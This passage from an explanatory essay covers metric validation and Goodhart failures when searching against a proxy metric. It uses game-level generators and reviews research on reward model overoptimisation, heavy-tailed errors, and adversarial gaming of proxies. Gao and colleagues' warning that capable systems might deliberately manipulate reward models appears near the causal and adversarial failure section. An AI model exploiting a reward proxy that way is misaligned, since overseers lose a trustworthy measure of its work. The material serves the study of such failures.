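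There are often more tests than metrics. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of metrics for generated text, notes that researchers validate metrics on different tasks and datasets, with different correlation coefficients, significance tests and amounts of human data. If someone tries several of these options and reports only the most favourable result, each option tried adds a chance of a false positive. A reader who sees only the final result cannot correct for this.

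Choosing the metric with the highest sample correlation also inflates the estimate when the metrics do work. Suppose 14 metrics all have a true correlation of 0.30, their sampling errors are independent, and the designer tests them on 50 levels. The chosen metric will show a correlation of about 0.51 on average, even though it is no better than the others.

Requiring significance also inflates the estimated correlation, even with a single metric. With ten generators, a correlation has to reach about 0.63 to be significant at the 5% level, so if the true value is 0.3, every significant positive result will overstate it at least twofold. Card and colleagues give the example of two dialogue systems, A and B, where 65% of people prefer B. With 25 participants, at least 18 (72%) must choose B for the result to be significant. The study has only about 30% power, and any significant result in B's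 favour exaggerates its lead. A small study can also produce a significant result in favour of the worse system.

To remove this inflation, the designer can choose a metric on one set of rated levels, then calculate its correlation on a second set that played no part in the choice. In the example with 14 equal metrics, the chosen metric's correlation on the second set would average about 0.30. The same applies to a language model used as a judge, where the designer may try dozens of versions of the instructions. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises researchers to tune a judge only on data separate from the human-labelled items in their study. If the judge then does badly on those items, they may improve it, but they have to check the new version on other held-out data.

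Showing that one metric is better than another usually takes more data than showing that either one works. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* tested this by weakening ROUGE-1, which counts single words, so that it scored only a random part of each summary. Williams' test, a common method for comparing two correlations, almost never detected that the full version was better. A permutation test, which randomly swaps the two metrics' scores many times to see how large a difference chance can produce, detected the difference most often of the three methods compared.

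### Many artefacts from a few generators

Hervé and Salge suggest that future studies could have each generator produce several settlements and ask people to rate them all. Twenty settlements from each of ten generators would give 200 data points instead of ten. But settlements by the same generator resemble each other, so these 200 would carry less information than 200 settlements by different generators.

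Let a be the share of the metric's variance that lies between generators, b the same share for the ratings, and m the number of settlements per generator. If the metric and the ratings are in truth unrelated, the variance of the sample correlation is larger than for independent settlements by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × a × b.

In Hervé and Salge's data, some metrics, such as the number of block types, separated the generators clearly, so a can be high. With a = 0.9, b = 0.5 and m = 20, the factor is 9.6, and the 200 settlements give about as much information as 21 independent ones. A researcher who used n = 200 in the formulas would find a significant correlation about half the time for a metric with no real relation to the ratings. Even the ten generators in the actual study are not fully independent, because two developers made four of them.

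*A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics using Resampling Methods* used three datasets of rated summaries to measure the effect of ignoring this. The researchers repeatedly split each dataset into two halves with no systems or documents in common. They calculated a 95% confidence interval for a metric's system-level correlation from one half and checked whether the interval contained the correlation in the other half.

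The intervals came from bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing new datasets at random from the original, allowing repeats, and measuring how much the correlation varies. Redrawing only the documents and keeping the systems fixed gave intervals that contained the other half's correlation just 58% to 70% of the time. Redrawing both raised this to 82% to 98%. No method should be expected to reach exactly 95%, because the other half's correlation also has sampling error, but the gap between the two methods is large.

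The corrected intervals are wide. For ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, the interval for the system-level Kendall correlation was −0.09 to 0.84 on a dataset with 16 systems and 100 documents. That interval includes zero, so even with 1,600 summaries, the metric may be worthless for ranking systems. On another dataset, with 58 systems and 48 documents, the interval was 0.49 to 0.74. *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (2022) also found large intervals for summary metrics, which shrank as the sample grew.

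Whether to collect more artefacts or more generators depends on the claim. To find out whether a metric suits one generator, a designer needs many independent artefacts from that generator. A general claim about Minecraft settlements requires artefacts from many generators. Summerville and colleagues' 1,437 levels all came from one generator, so the narrow interval around 0.23 applies only to levels of that kind.

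### Noise in the ratings

Random error in people's ratings lowers the observed correlation, as it did in the Mario study, and so does random error in the metric:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the ratings × reliability of the metric).

Reliability is the share of variance in scores that is not random error. It is 1 for a metric that always gives the same artefact the same score, but can be lower for a language model whose answers vary. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to ratings of words, recommends at least two sets of human ratings, so that researchers can tell whether a low correlation comes from a poor model or poor ratings.

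Averaging several people's ratings makes them more reliable. If two people's ratings correlate at ρ, the average of k people has a reliability of kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). For visual aesthetics in the Mario levels, ρ was 0.38, and correcting the metric's correlation of 0.23 for noise gave about 0.37. If those two figures were exact, the effect of collecting more ratings per level would be:

| People rating each level | Highest possible correlation | Expected correlation for this metric | Levels for 80% power | Total ratings |
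|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 146 | 146 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.32 | 72 | 360 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 63 | 630 |

When ratings are hard to collect and levels are easy to generate, having one person rate each of many levels is more efficient than having ten people rate the same few. Extra raters are more useful when artefacts are scarce. Hervé and Salge had 8 to 11 judges, so noise in the ratings was probably a smaller problem for them than having too few generators, which more judges could not have fixed.

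Correcting for noise does not make an estimate more certain. Dividing 0.23 by √0.38 also divides both ends of its interval, giving 0.29 to 0.45, and this still treats ρ as exact. Averaging more raters does not remove a bias they all share, such as a preference for crowded levels.

### Getting more from a small number of ratings

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, writes that researchers typically report how well a language model agrees with human raters and treat that as enough to replace them, but have little guidance on how many human ratings to keep. Several recent methods supplement a small sample of human ratings with automatic scores.

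*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating a judge's correlation with people more accurately by choosing which texts people rate. The method draws, for example, 20 random subsets of the texts and calculates how well the judge agrees with other language models on each, which costs almost nothing. It then picks the subset where this agreement is closest to the figure for the whole collection, and people rate only those texts. Across 15 datasets, the average error was 18.7% lower than with a random subset, and the method needed 32.5% fewer human ratings for the same accuracy. It assumes that a subset typical of the judge's agreement with other models is also typical of its agreement with people.

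*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) compares two systems by combining human ratings with metric scores. People rate both systems' outputs for a random sample of inputs, and the metric scores the outputs for many more. The method uses the sample to estimate the metric's error, then subtracts that error from the metric's overall result. The estimate is unbiased even if the metric is badly biased. When there are many more metric scores than human ratings, the share of human ratings saved is approximately the square of the correlation, across inputs, between the systems' difference in human rating and their difference in metric score. A correlation of 0.7 saves about half of the ratings, and one of 0.23 saves about 5%.

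*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* advises against using a judge whose squared correlation with people is below 0.2 (a correlation below about 0.45). Of the best metrics for the three qualities in the Mario study, only the one for difficulty, at 0.72, would meet that threshold.

A designer could use the same approach to compare searched levels with unsearched ones, as long as people rate a random sample of both. If the metric has become less accurate on the searched levels, the human ratings will correct for it. The saving would then be smaller, because it depends on how well the metric tracks ratings on those levels.

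### Rare artefacts in a random sample

Hervé and Salge doubted that their metrics were suitable to optimise on their own, however well they ranked the ten generators. A settlement with as many light-emitting blocks as possible, or with every type of block in Minecraft, would not be good. More generators like those ten would have narrowed the confidence intervals, but would have produced few or no such settlements.

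The same can happen with artefacts that a generator does produce, if they are rare. Suppose a metric correlates with quality at 0.72 and both are normally distributed. If the 0.1% of levels with the highest scores were instead terrible, three standard deviations below average quality, the correlation over all levels would fall only to 0.70. A random sample of 1,437 levels would contain one or two of the terrible ones on average, and about a quarter of such samples would contain none. Collecting 100,000 ratings would establish the correlation almost exactly, but 0.70 would still suggest a good metric. Yet a best-of-1,000 search would return a terrible level 63% of the time, and a best-of-10,000 search would almost always return one.

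## Why theory expects a correlated metric to fail at its highest scores

Searching for high scores on a well-correlated metric produces bad artefacts when the metric's errors are concentrated among its highest scores. If the errors are spread evenly, search does no harm but improves quality less than the scores suggest. Several theoretical results show what happens under particular patterns of error, and some show how much protection a correlation gives when the pattern is unknown.

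### When metric and quality are jointly normal

Put the metric and human-judged quality on scales with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and suppose that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. An artefact with metric score s then has an average quality of ρ × s. The average quality of a best-of-N winner is therefore ρ times the expected maximum of N normal draws. With ρ = 0.5:

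| N | Average metric score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 |

The winner's quality is only half its score, because a top score usually comes partly from quality and partly from a lucky error. The winner's average quality still rises with N, so this metric is safe at any search pressure. About 8% of best-of-100 winners are worse than the average unsearched artefact, compared with half of all unsearched artefacts.

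The gains do get expensive. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds 0.37 standard deviations of quality for 900 more evaluations.

### A rare kind of artefact that the metric overrates

Now suppose that 99% of the artefacts follow this pattern with a higher correlation, 0.8, and that the other 1% each score 4 on the metric but −2 on quality. These might be levels with so many enemies that nobody can finish them.

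The correlation over all artefacts is still about 0.66, and a random sample of 40 artefacts contains none of the bad kind 67% of the time. As with the rare, terrible levels described earlier, search finds them much more easily:

| N | Average metric score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.02 |
| 10 | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| 12 | 1.90 | 0.93 |
| 30 | 2.55 | 0.69 |
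| 100 | 3.45 | −0.52 |
| 1,000 | 4.01 | −1.83 |

When N = 10, the probability that none of the ten draws is a bad artefact is 0.99^10, or 90%. In that case the winner's average quality is 0.8 × 1.54 = 1.23. Otherwise a bad artefact almost certainly wins, with quality −2. The weighted average of the two cases is 0.92. As N grows, the winners in draws without a bad artefact get slightly better, but such draws become much less likely. Average quality peaks at N = 12, and from about N = 70 search is worse than no search, even though the average metric score keeps rising with N.

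If the search continues for long enough, quality recovers. The bad artefacts all score exactly 4, and beyond about N = 15,000 an ordinary artefact scores above 4 often enough to bring average quality back above the unsearched level. This recovery depends on a limit to how far the metric overrates bad artefacts.

### How best-of-N weights the percentiles

The two examples are cases of a general formula. Let Q(u) be the average quality of artefacts at percentile u of the metric, with u running from 0 to 1. Best-of-N returns an artefact at percentile u with probability density N·u^(N−1), the same density that gives its KL divergence, so the average quality of the winner is

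V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, taken from 0 to 1.

In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) use this identity, taken from earlier work, to find out when quality can fall. The formula averages quality over the metric's percentiles, with weights that shift quickly towards the top as N grows. The top 1% of scores has 10% of the weight at N = 10, 47% at N = 64, and practically all of it at N = 1,000.

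The identity requires only that the draws are independent, the scores do not tie, and quality is bounded. It does not require normal distributions or any particular kind of error.

Only the ranking of the scores determines which candidates win, so taking the logarithm of the metric or squeezing it between 0 and 1 doesn't change the winners unless it creates ties.

V(N) cannot change direction more often than Q(u) does. If average quality rises across all the metric's percentiles, more search never lowers V(N). If Q rises to a single peak and then declines, V(N) also has a single peak, so once an extra draw stops helping, no later draw will help. In the earlier example, Q rises, falls at the overrated artefacts and rises again at the very top, and V(N) does the same.

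An extra draw changes the outcome only when it beats the current best, so its value depends on how Q changes around percentile N/(N + 1), which is the 99th when N = 99. A defect confined to the top 1% of scores has little effect on best-of-5 but a large effect on best-of-500.

Gui and colleagues conclude that no test up to a given N can rule out a fall in quality at a larger N. If two metrics give the same Q except within the top share δ of artefacts, their average results differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)^N of the full range of quality. With δ at one in 100,000, the maximum difference is about 1% of the range at N = 1,000 but nearly all of it at N = 1,000,000.

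### Four patterns of error

Gui and colleagues explain what makes Q bend down when a metric's score is quality plus a random error. For example, suppose that half of all levels are good (quality 1), half are bad (quality 0), and a level scores 10. Either the level is good and the error is 9, or it is bad and the error is 10. How likely it is to be good depends on how much rarer an error of 10 is than an error of 9.

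The table gives the chance that a level with a given score is good, for four kinds of error. The normal error in the second column has a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace error has a scale of 1, and its tails shrink exponentially. The Student's t error has three degrees of freedom, and its tails shrink only as a power of the error. In the last column the error is normal, with a standard deviation of 1 for good levels and 2 for bad ones.

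| Score | Normal | Laplace | Student's t | Normal, wider for bad levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% | 67% |
| 4 | 97% | 73% | 71% | 14% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% | practically 0% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 73% | 51% | practically 0% |

**Normal error** makes search safe. An error of 10 standard deviations is thousands of times rarer than an error of 9, so a very high score is strong evidence of quality. As N grows, the average quality of best-of-N winners approaches the highest possible. When quality varies continuously, the remaining gap shrinks slowly, in proportion to 1/√(ln N).

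With **Laplace error**, each extra point above a score of 1 makes a score rarer by the same factor among good and bad levels, so the chance that a level is good stays at 73% however high the score. Searching for higher scores then wastes computation but does no harm.

With **heavy-tailed error**, such as Student's t, quality peaks and then declines as the search budget N grows. An error of 100 is nearly as common as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of the level's quality, and the chance that the level is good falls back to 50%, the rate among all levels. Gui and colleagues calculated that the best budget for this example is N = 11. With five degrees of freedom, where large errors are less common, the best N is between 22 and 24. The metric is unsafe to optimise beyond the peak because quality falls, though it ends no worse than that of an unsearched level.

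**Error that is largest where quality is low** can make search worse than picking at random, even when the error is normally distributed. In the last column, a level scoring above about 2.85 is more likely to be bad than good. Roughly 5% of levels score that high, and only about 30% of those are good. As N grows, best-of-N becomes almost certain to return a bad level. In general, it converges on the quality category with the widest errors, provided one category has wider errors than all the others. If the errors were widest for excellent levels, this would help the search.

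The last pattern seems the most worrying for learned metrics. A model trained mostly on ratings of playable levels has had little chance to learn how people would rate broken ones, so its errors could well be larger on broken levels. This is a plausible guess, and the theorem does not depend on it.

The correlation coefficient does not show which pattern applies. In this example it is 0.33 for the Laplace error, which leads to a plateau, 0.28 for Student's t, which leads to a return to 50%, and 0.30 for the unequal normal errors, which lead to a collapse to zero. Under heavy-tailed error, a stronger correlation delays the decline but does not prevent it. In simulations with one such error, Gui and colleagues found that increasing the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 raised the best N from 12 to 32.

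A metric can fail at its highest scores even if very few of its errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose its errors are normal for 99.99% of artefacts and heavy-tailed for the rest. Nearly all of the most extreme scores will come from that 0.01%, so as the search grows, the quality of the top-scoring artefact eventually returns to the average. But 99% of searches over N = 100 candidates would include no such artefact, and the metric would look safe.

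The results for the first three patterns assume that quality is bounded and that the error is independent of it. If quality can take extreme values, the outcome depends on whether its tail or the error's is heavier. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the metric as the sum of goal and error, and finds only a weak effect when the error is normal. When the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than the goal's, the correlation between metric and goal becomes negative among the top metric values, so higher scores in that range tend to indicate lower quality.

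### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

The usual penalty on KL divergence is meant to keep a trained generator where the metric is accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely when the metric's errors have heavy tails.

For example, suppose a generator's outputs score above t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. One output in a billion then scores above 1,000, and these outputs score 1,500 on average. Training could raise their probability from one in a billion to one in a thousand without changing anything else.

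1. The average score rises by about 0.001 × 1,500 = 1.5.
2. The KL divergence is about 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.000000001), or 0.014 nats. A small correction for the other outputs brings it to 0.013, about a fifteenth of the value for best-of-2.
3. The average quality hardly changes, because 999 outputs in 1,000 are as they were before.

The same gain in average score requires less KL divergence when it comes from rarer outputs. If training instead increases the share of outputs scoring above 1,000,000 to one in a million, the average again rises by 1.5, but the divergence is only about 0.00003 nats. A trained generator can therefore reach any average score at any KL divergence above zero.

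With thinner tails, such a small change can no longer raise the average as much. If the share above t were e^(−t), the same increase in the average would take about 1 nat no matter how rare the outputs were, and with a normal tail the number of nats needed would grow with t.

Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, meaning an arbitrarily high metric score with no more quality than the original generator had. They show that such generators exist, but not that training will find them. They think training more often raises the score and the KL divergence together, in which case quality may rise too. They also prove a similar result that does not depend on KL divergence, for a search that accepts any artefact scoring above a threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than quality's, average quality returns to the level it had without any search as the threshold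 rises.

Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that if the metric's error always lies within a range of width M, a search with a KL divergence of d can change the average error by at most M√(d/2). A search held to 0.02 nats could add no more than a tenth of M. At the 3.2 nats of best-of-64, the bound exceeds M and is uninformative, because the average error can't change by more than M anyway.

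In contrast to their first result, Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, average quality rises without limit as the penalty weakens, assuming that quality has no upper limit. The ideal solution multiplies each artefact's probability by e^(score/β). Since the score is quality plus error, this factor splits into e^(quality/β) × e^(error/β). When quality and error are independent, the error factor does not change how often each level of quality appears, so quality rises as it would if the developer had maximised it directly.

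That result depends heavily on the metric's errors being independent of quality, and weaker conditions that sound sufficient are not. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is standard normal and the metric is exact except for artefacts within one standard deviation of average, where it adds a normal error with mean 0 and variance 4. The metric is unbiased at every level of quality, its errors are light-tailed, and its correlation with quality is 0.52. But the highest scores nearly all come from middling artefacts with large errors, so average quality stops rising as scores increase. The paper gives the limit as 0, while working through the distributions gives 1, the top of the band where the metric errs. With either limit, higher scores no longer bring unlimited gains in quality.

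They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 30,000 random token strings with each of two small open reward models, and used one of these, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts from the language model Llama 7B-chat. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one was ambiguous. They then searched separately for strings that Starling scores too highly, but found none that could produce the catastrophe. A generator that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a divergence of about 13 nats, but its average score would rise by less than 0.03.

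This is modest evidence, from two models, that heavy tails are not the usual problem. No sample can rule out rare extremes among more than 10^2000 possible strings. But if the errors were both light-tailed and independent of quality, the overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed in reward models should not have happened. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of quality, because the features that earn undeserved reward also make the output worse. They acknowledge that OpenAI's reward models may instead have had heavy-tailed errors while the open ones did not.

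### How much protection a correlation gives by itself

A designer rarely knows the pattern of a metric's errors. She may know only how well the metric correlates with quality on her generator's output. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) studies metrics in these terms, using their correlation r with the true objective under the base policy, which for a level designer is the generator before any search. It measures how far optimisation has moved from that generator with the chi-squared divergence, χ², the average of (q(y)/p(y) − 1)² over the original generator's outputs, where p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of output y before and after search. When search makes an output many times more common, χ² penalises it much more heavily than KL divergence does. In the proofs, the term √((1 − r²)χ²) counts against the metric score, and it is small only if the correlation is near 1 or the search stays near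 the original distribution.

The same quantities give an exact answer for best-of-N. Write quality as r × metric plus a remainder, with both metric and quality standardised. The remainder is uncorrelated with the metric and has variance 1 − r², but it can otherwise take any form. For best-of-N, χ² = (N − 1)²/(2N − 1). In the worst case, the remainder drops exactly where best-of-N puts its extra weight, and average quality then falls below the unsearched level unless the correlation is at least

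√(1 − m²/χ²),

where m is the average metric score of the winner. With normally distributed scores, this gives:

| N | Lowest correlation that rules out harm |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.67 |
| 64 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 |

A correlation therefore justifies some search. The best metric for difficulty in the larger Mario study had a correlation of 0.72. If its scores were normally distributed and a designer wanted difficult levels, that correlation would guarantee that searching up to N = 13 did not reduce average difficulty. Almost no published correlation for single artefacts is high enough to give the same guarantee at N = 64 or more.

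These figures are worst cases, so a real metric with a lower correlation may still work well. They refer to the true correlation over the generator's output, not to an estimate from a sample. They rule out only a fall in quality below its level without search, so quality could still peak at a smaller N and then decline.

The guarantee disappears for searches that create new artefacts. If evolution produces a level that the original generator could never have made, p(y) is zero for that level, so χ² and KL divergence are both infinite. Any confidence in the result must then come from something other than a correlation measured on the generator's own output.

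### Search that leaves the rated population

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways in which a measure can fail when it is optimised. They stress that the size of the effect depends on the amount of optimisation power applied to the measure.

Regressional failure is the shortfall that occurs in the jointly normal case. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height and ability are correlated, but the tallest candidate will usually not be the best player. The paper describes this kind of failure as the easiest to overcome, because anyone who knows the correlation can discount the score accordingly. With ρ = 0.5, a designer who halves the predicted gain will be right on average.

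Extremal failure happens when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the correlation held. For example, a search might produce a Mario level with 60 enemies when no rated level had more than 15. *Embedded Agency* compares regressional failure to interpolating within data and extremal failure to extrapolating from it. Extremal failure is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the metric and human ratings can change abruptly outside the rated range. Evolutionary search is particularly exposed because a long run can move far from anything people have rated.

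Causal failure occurs when a metric and quality are correlated but neither causes the other, so changing the metric does not change quality. In Gao and colleagues' example, informative answers tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to favour length. Search then produces longer answers that are no more informative. The horizontal spread of enemies in Mario levels looked like a similar case. Selection among existing artefacts can cause this failure, but a search that edits artefacts makes it more likely, because it can increase length or spread without changing anything else.

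*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises adversarial failure as adversaries attempting to game the chosen proxy, which requires them to know about the metric. An evolutionary algorithm does not intend to game its metric, but a person who enters a generator in a competition might. Gao and colleagues did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial failure, because their models were not capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their findings might not hold for more capable systems.

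The four categories help a designer think of what could go wrong, but they do not predict how much search is possible before a particular metric fails. Several of them can also occur in the same search.

### Metrics that leave something out

Metrics also fail when they ignore part of what people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case without any random error. In the model, people want more of each of several attributes, but resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The metric counts only some of the attributes.

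Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and total utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four values may add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The metric counts revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure than well-being.

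Suppose the system starts with 1 for each of the two measured attributes and 7 for each of the others, and that no attribute can go below 0. Optimisation could follow this path:

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Metric | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

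Optimising the metric helps at first because revenue and engagement, the two attributes it measures, were in short supply. Past the midpoint, the system loses more value in diversity and well-being than it gains in revenue and engagement. When the metric reaches its highest score, overall value is lower than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at some final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value, because lowering it is never counted as a loss and can free resources for even a small increase in the metric. They also prove that the loss in utility becomes arbitrarily large if the attributes contribute separately to utility and to resource use, further gains in each attribute eventually add almost no utility for the resources they use, and at least one omitted attribute can become bad enough. Under these conditions, the result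 holds for any metric that omits an attribute and any search algorithm that optimises the metric completely.

A level of fixed size fits the model reasonably well, because enemies, power-ups, scenery and room to move compete for the same space. A metric that counts only enemies and power-ups rewards filling every gap with them. Full optimisation would therefore drive down scenery and room to move, even if all four attributes had risen and fallen together in earlier designs, giving the metric an excellent correlation with utility.

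The theorem does not cover every case. The loss may be small if the omitted attribute cannot get very bad, or if it does not compete with the measured ones for resources. A search that stops early may never pass the peak in utility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, close to the starting point, optimisation improves utility if the metric includes the attributes people currently care about most and the search does not waste resources. If the search cannot change the omitted attributes, as in the earlier system that searched for symmetrical Mario levels, every gain in a properly constructed metric is a real gain.

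### The same metric under different searches

A metric that ruins one search can be nearly harmless under another. Wahi constructed a model small enough to calculate exactly, with only five possible outputs:

| Output | Probability without search | True quality | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
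| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Metric A scores the three common outputs almost correctly but overrates the two rare ones. Metric B gives its top score to the most common output, which is worthless, and scores nearly all the others correctly.

Wahi compares three ways of optimising. One is best-of-N, up to N = 4,096. Another represents flexible training and finds the best distribution over the five outputs under a KL penalty, which becomes steadily weaker. The last represents rewriting a prompt. It can shift probability towards one end of the list or the other, but only along a fixed pattern and up to a fixed limit. These are the average qualities when each search reaches its limit:

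| Search | Metric A | Metric B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Best-of-N | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Training with a weak KL penalty | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Limited prompt changes | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Under metric A, best-of-N reaches a quality of 0.68 at N = 8 and then declines as it finds the rare outputs more often. From N = 87, it is worse than no search. Flexible training also peaks, at about 0.67, and then declines. The limited search avoids most of the damage because it cannot concentrate on output e alone, since any shift toward e also makes the excellent output c more common.

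Its limits do not help under metric B, because the overrated output already makes up half of what the generator produces, so a small shift is enough to exploit the metric.

The distance a search moves from the original generator is therefore a poor guide to the danger. Wahi gives another example, with three equally likely outputs, one of which the metric overrates. A change of 0.28 nats that moves probability away from this output reduces the average overrating, but a change of only 0.013 nats towards it increases the average. The danger depends on whether the search can reach the metric's errors and whether doing so raises the score.

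Wahi chose the numbers by hand, and the two formulas only stand in for real training and prompt writing. The model therefore proves that such reversals are possible but doesn't indicate how common they are. In this model, a correlation study could catch metric B's defect but not metric A's. Over the generator's ordinary output, metric B has a correlation of −0.43 with true quality, so any study of reasonable size would reject it, while metric A has a correlation of 0.93.

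## What happens when a model or exact check stands in for people

Finding the point where a metric stops tracking quality usually takes more judgements than people can give. If people preferred best-of-64 output to ordinary output 52% of the time, detecting that preference with 80% power would take about 4,900 comparisons. A full curve needs results for every metric at many values of N (64 in this example). Experimenters therefore often replace people with a large model or an exact check, such as a program that compares an answer with the known solution, which can score every output at every level of search pressure.

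One pool of outputs then gives the result for every N up to the size of the pool. Suppose a generator writes four answers, and the judge scores them 0, 1, 1 and 0, listed from the highest metric score to the lowest. There are six ways to draw two of the four. The first answer has the highest metric score in three of those pairs, the second in two and the third in one. The average judge score of the selected answer is 0.50 at N = 1 and N = 2, 0.25 at N = 3 and 0 at N = 4. Researchers average such curves over hundreds of prompts.

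### A large reward model as the judge

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment of this kind in four steps:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained language models to follow instructions, and treated its scores as the truth. Papers call this the gold model.
2. A language model wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions, and the gold model's scores determined which answer in each pair counted as better. This produced 100,000 comparisons, a tenth of which they kept for testing.
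3. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons.
4. They optimised answers against each small model, by best-of-N or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which reuses the design, explains that the gold model is larger than the others to imitate real use, where human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

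The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to each kind of search. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and set the gold score of unsearched output to zero. Then

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how much of the early gain is real, and β how fast the losses build up.

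Both formulas imply a long decline before search becomes worse than no search. The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. If a curve peaked at N = 19 (2 nats), best-of-N would beat unsearched output until about N = 8,100 (8 nats). The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. A designer who compares searched output only with unsearched output could therefore miss most of the decline.

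Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, then ran a search up to N = 60,000, and the formula predicted the results well. Their formula for reinforcement learning has a known flaw, an infinite slope at the start of training, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the small models' own scores.

Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. As size increased, β shrank smoothly, and in reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted every size. Under that formula, even a small drop in β, from 0.5α to 0.4α, would move the peak from about 7 nats to about 20 and make it a third higher.

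**More data** also helped reward models of every size, once they had about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, they predicted the gold labels barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons raised it substantially. The 2,000 figure is for language models trained on perfectly consistent labels. Human raters disagree, so a similar model might need more of their comparisons, while a tiny network whose only input is the gaps in a Mario level might need fewer.

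A larger generator gained less from the search because it started with better answers. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller generator's, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was about the same. Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters.

A penalty on KL divergence did not raise the gold score reached at any given divergence. Its effect was like that of stopping training earlier, although this may depend on the training settings. Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh labels and training a new reward model during the search. Their untested prediction is that the final gold score rises by βd ln k if k rounds each cover a distance d/k and α and β stay the same.

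Later work found a similar curve for direct alignment algorithms, which train the generator on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 judged the trained generator's answers better than human-written ones. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate, but did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

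### Simulated errors and mathematics answers

Gui and colleagues began with simulations, in which they knew the true quality of every artefact. Their 54 main conditions combined nine kinds of metric error with six correlations between 0.5 and 0.95. Average quality peaked and then declined in 24 conditions and kept rising up to N = 512 in 20. The other 10 levelled off or gave no clear result.

The 24 declines came from the four error distributions with the heaviest tails, at all six correlations. The proportion of declines therefore depends on which errors the researchers chose to simulate, and can't be used to estimate how often real metrics fail. The simulations are more informative about how far quality falls. Between its peak and N = 512, quality fell by half a standard deviation with the heaviest tails and a correlation of 0.5, but by only 0.02 standard deviations with a milder heavy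 tail and a correlation of 0.95.

In separate simulations, the errors were widest for bad artefacts, and quality declined at four of the six correlations. One of the failing metrics ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but quality fell by 0.6 standard deviations after N = 32.

The next experiment used real reward models. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 grade-school problems (GSM8K). Four open reward models scored each answer twice, once with the question and once without, and a program checked whether the final answer was correct.

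Only one of the 16 combinations showed a statistically clear decline. It was Tulu-3 8B, scoring the competition answers without their questions. Gui and colleagues ran two further tests to find out why:

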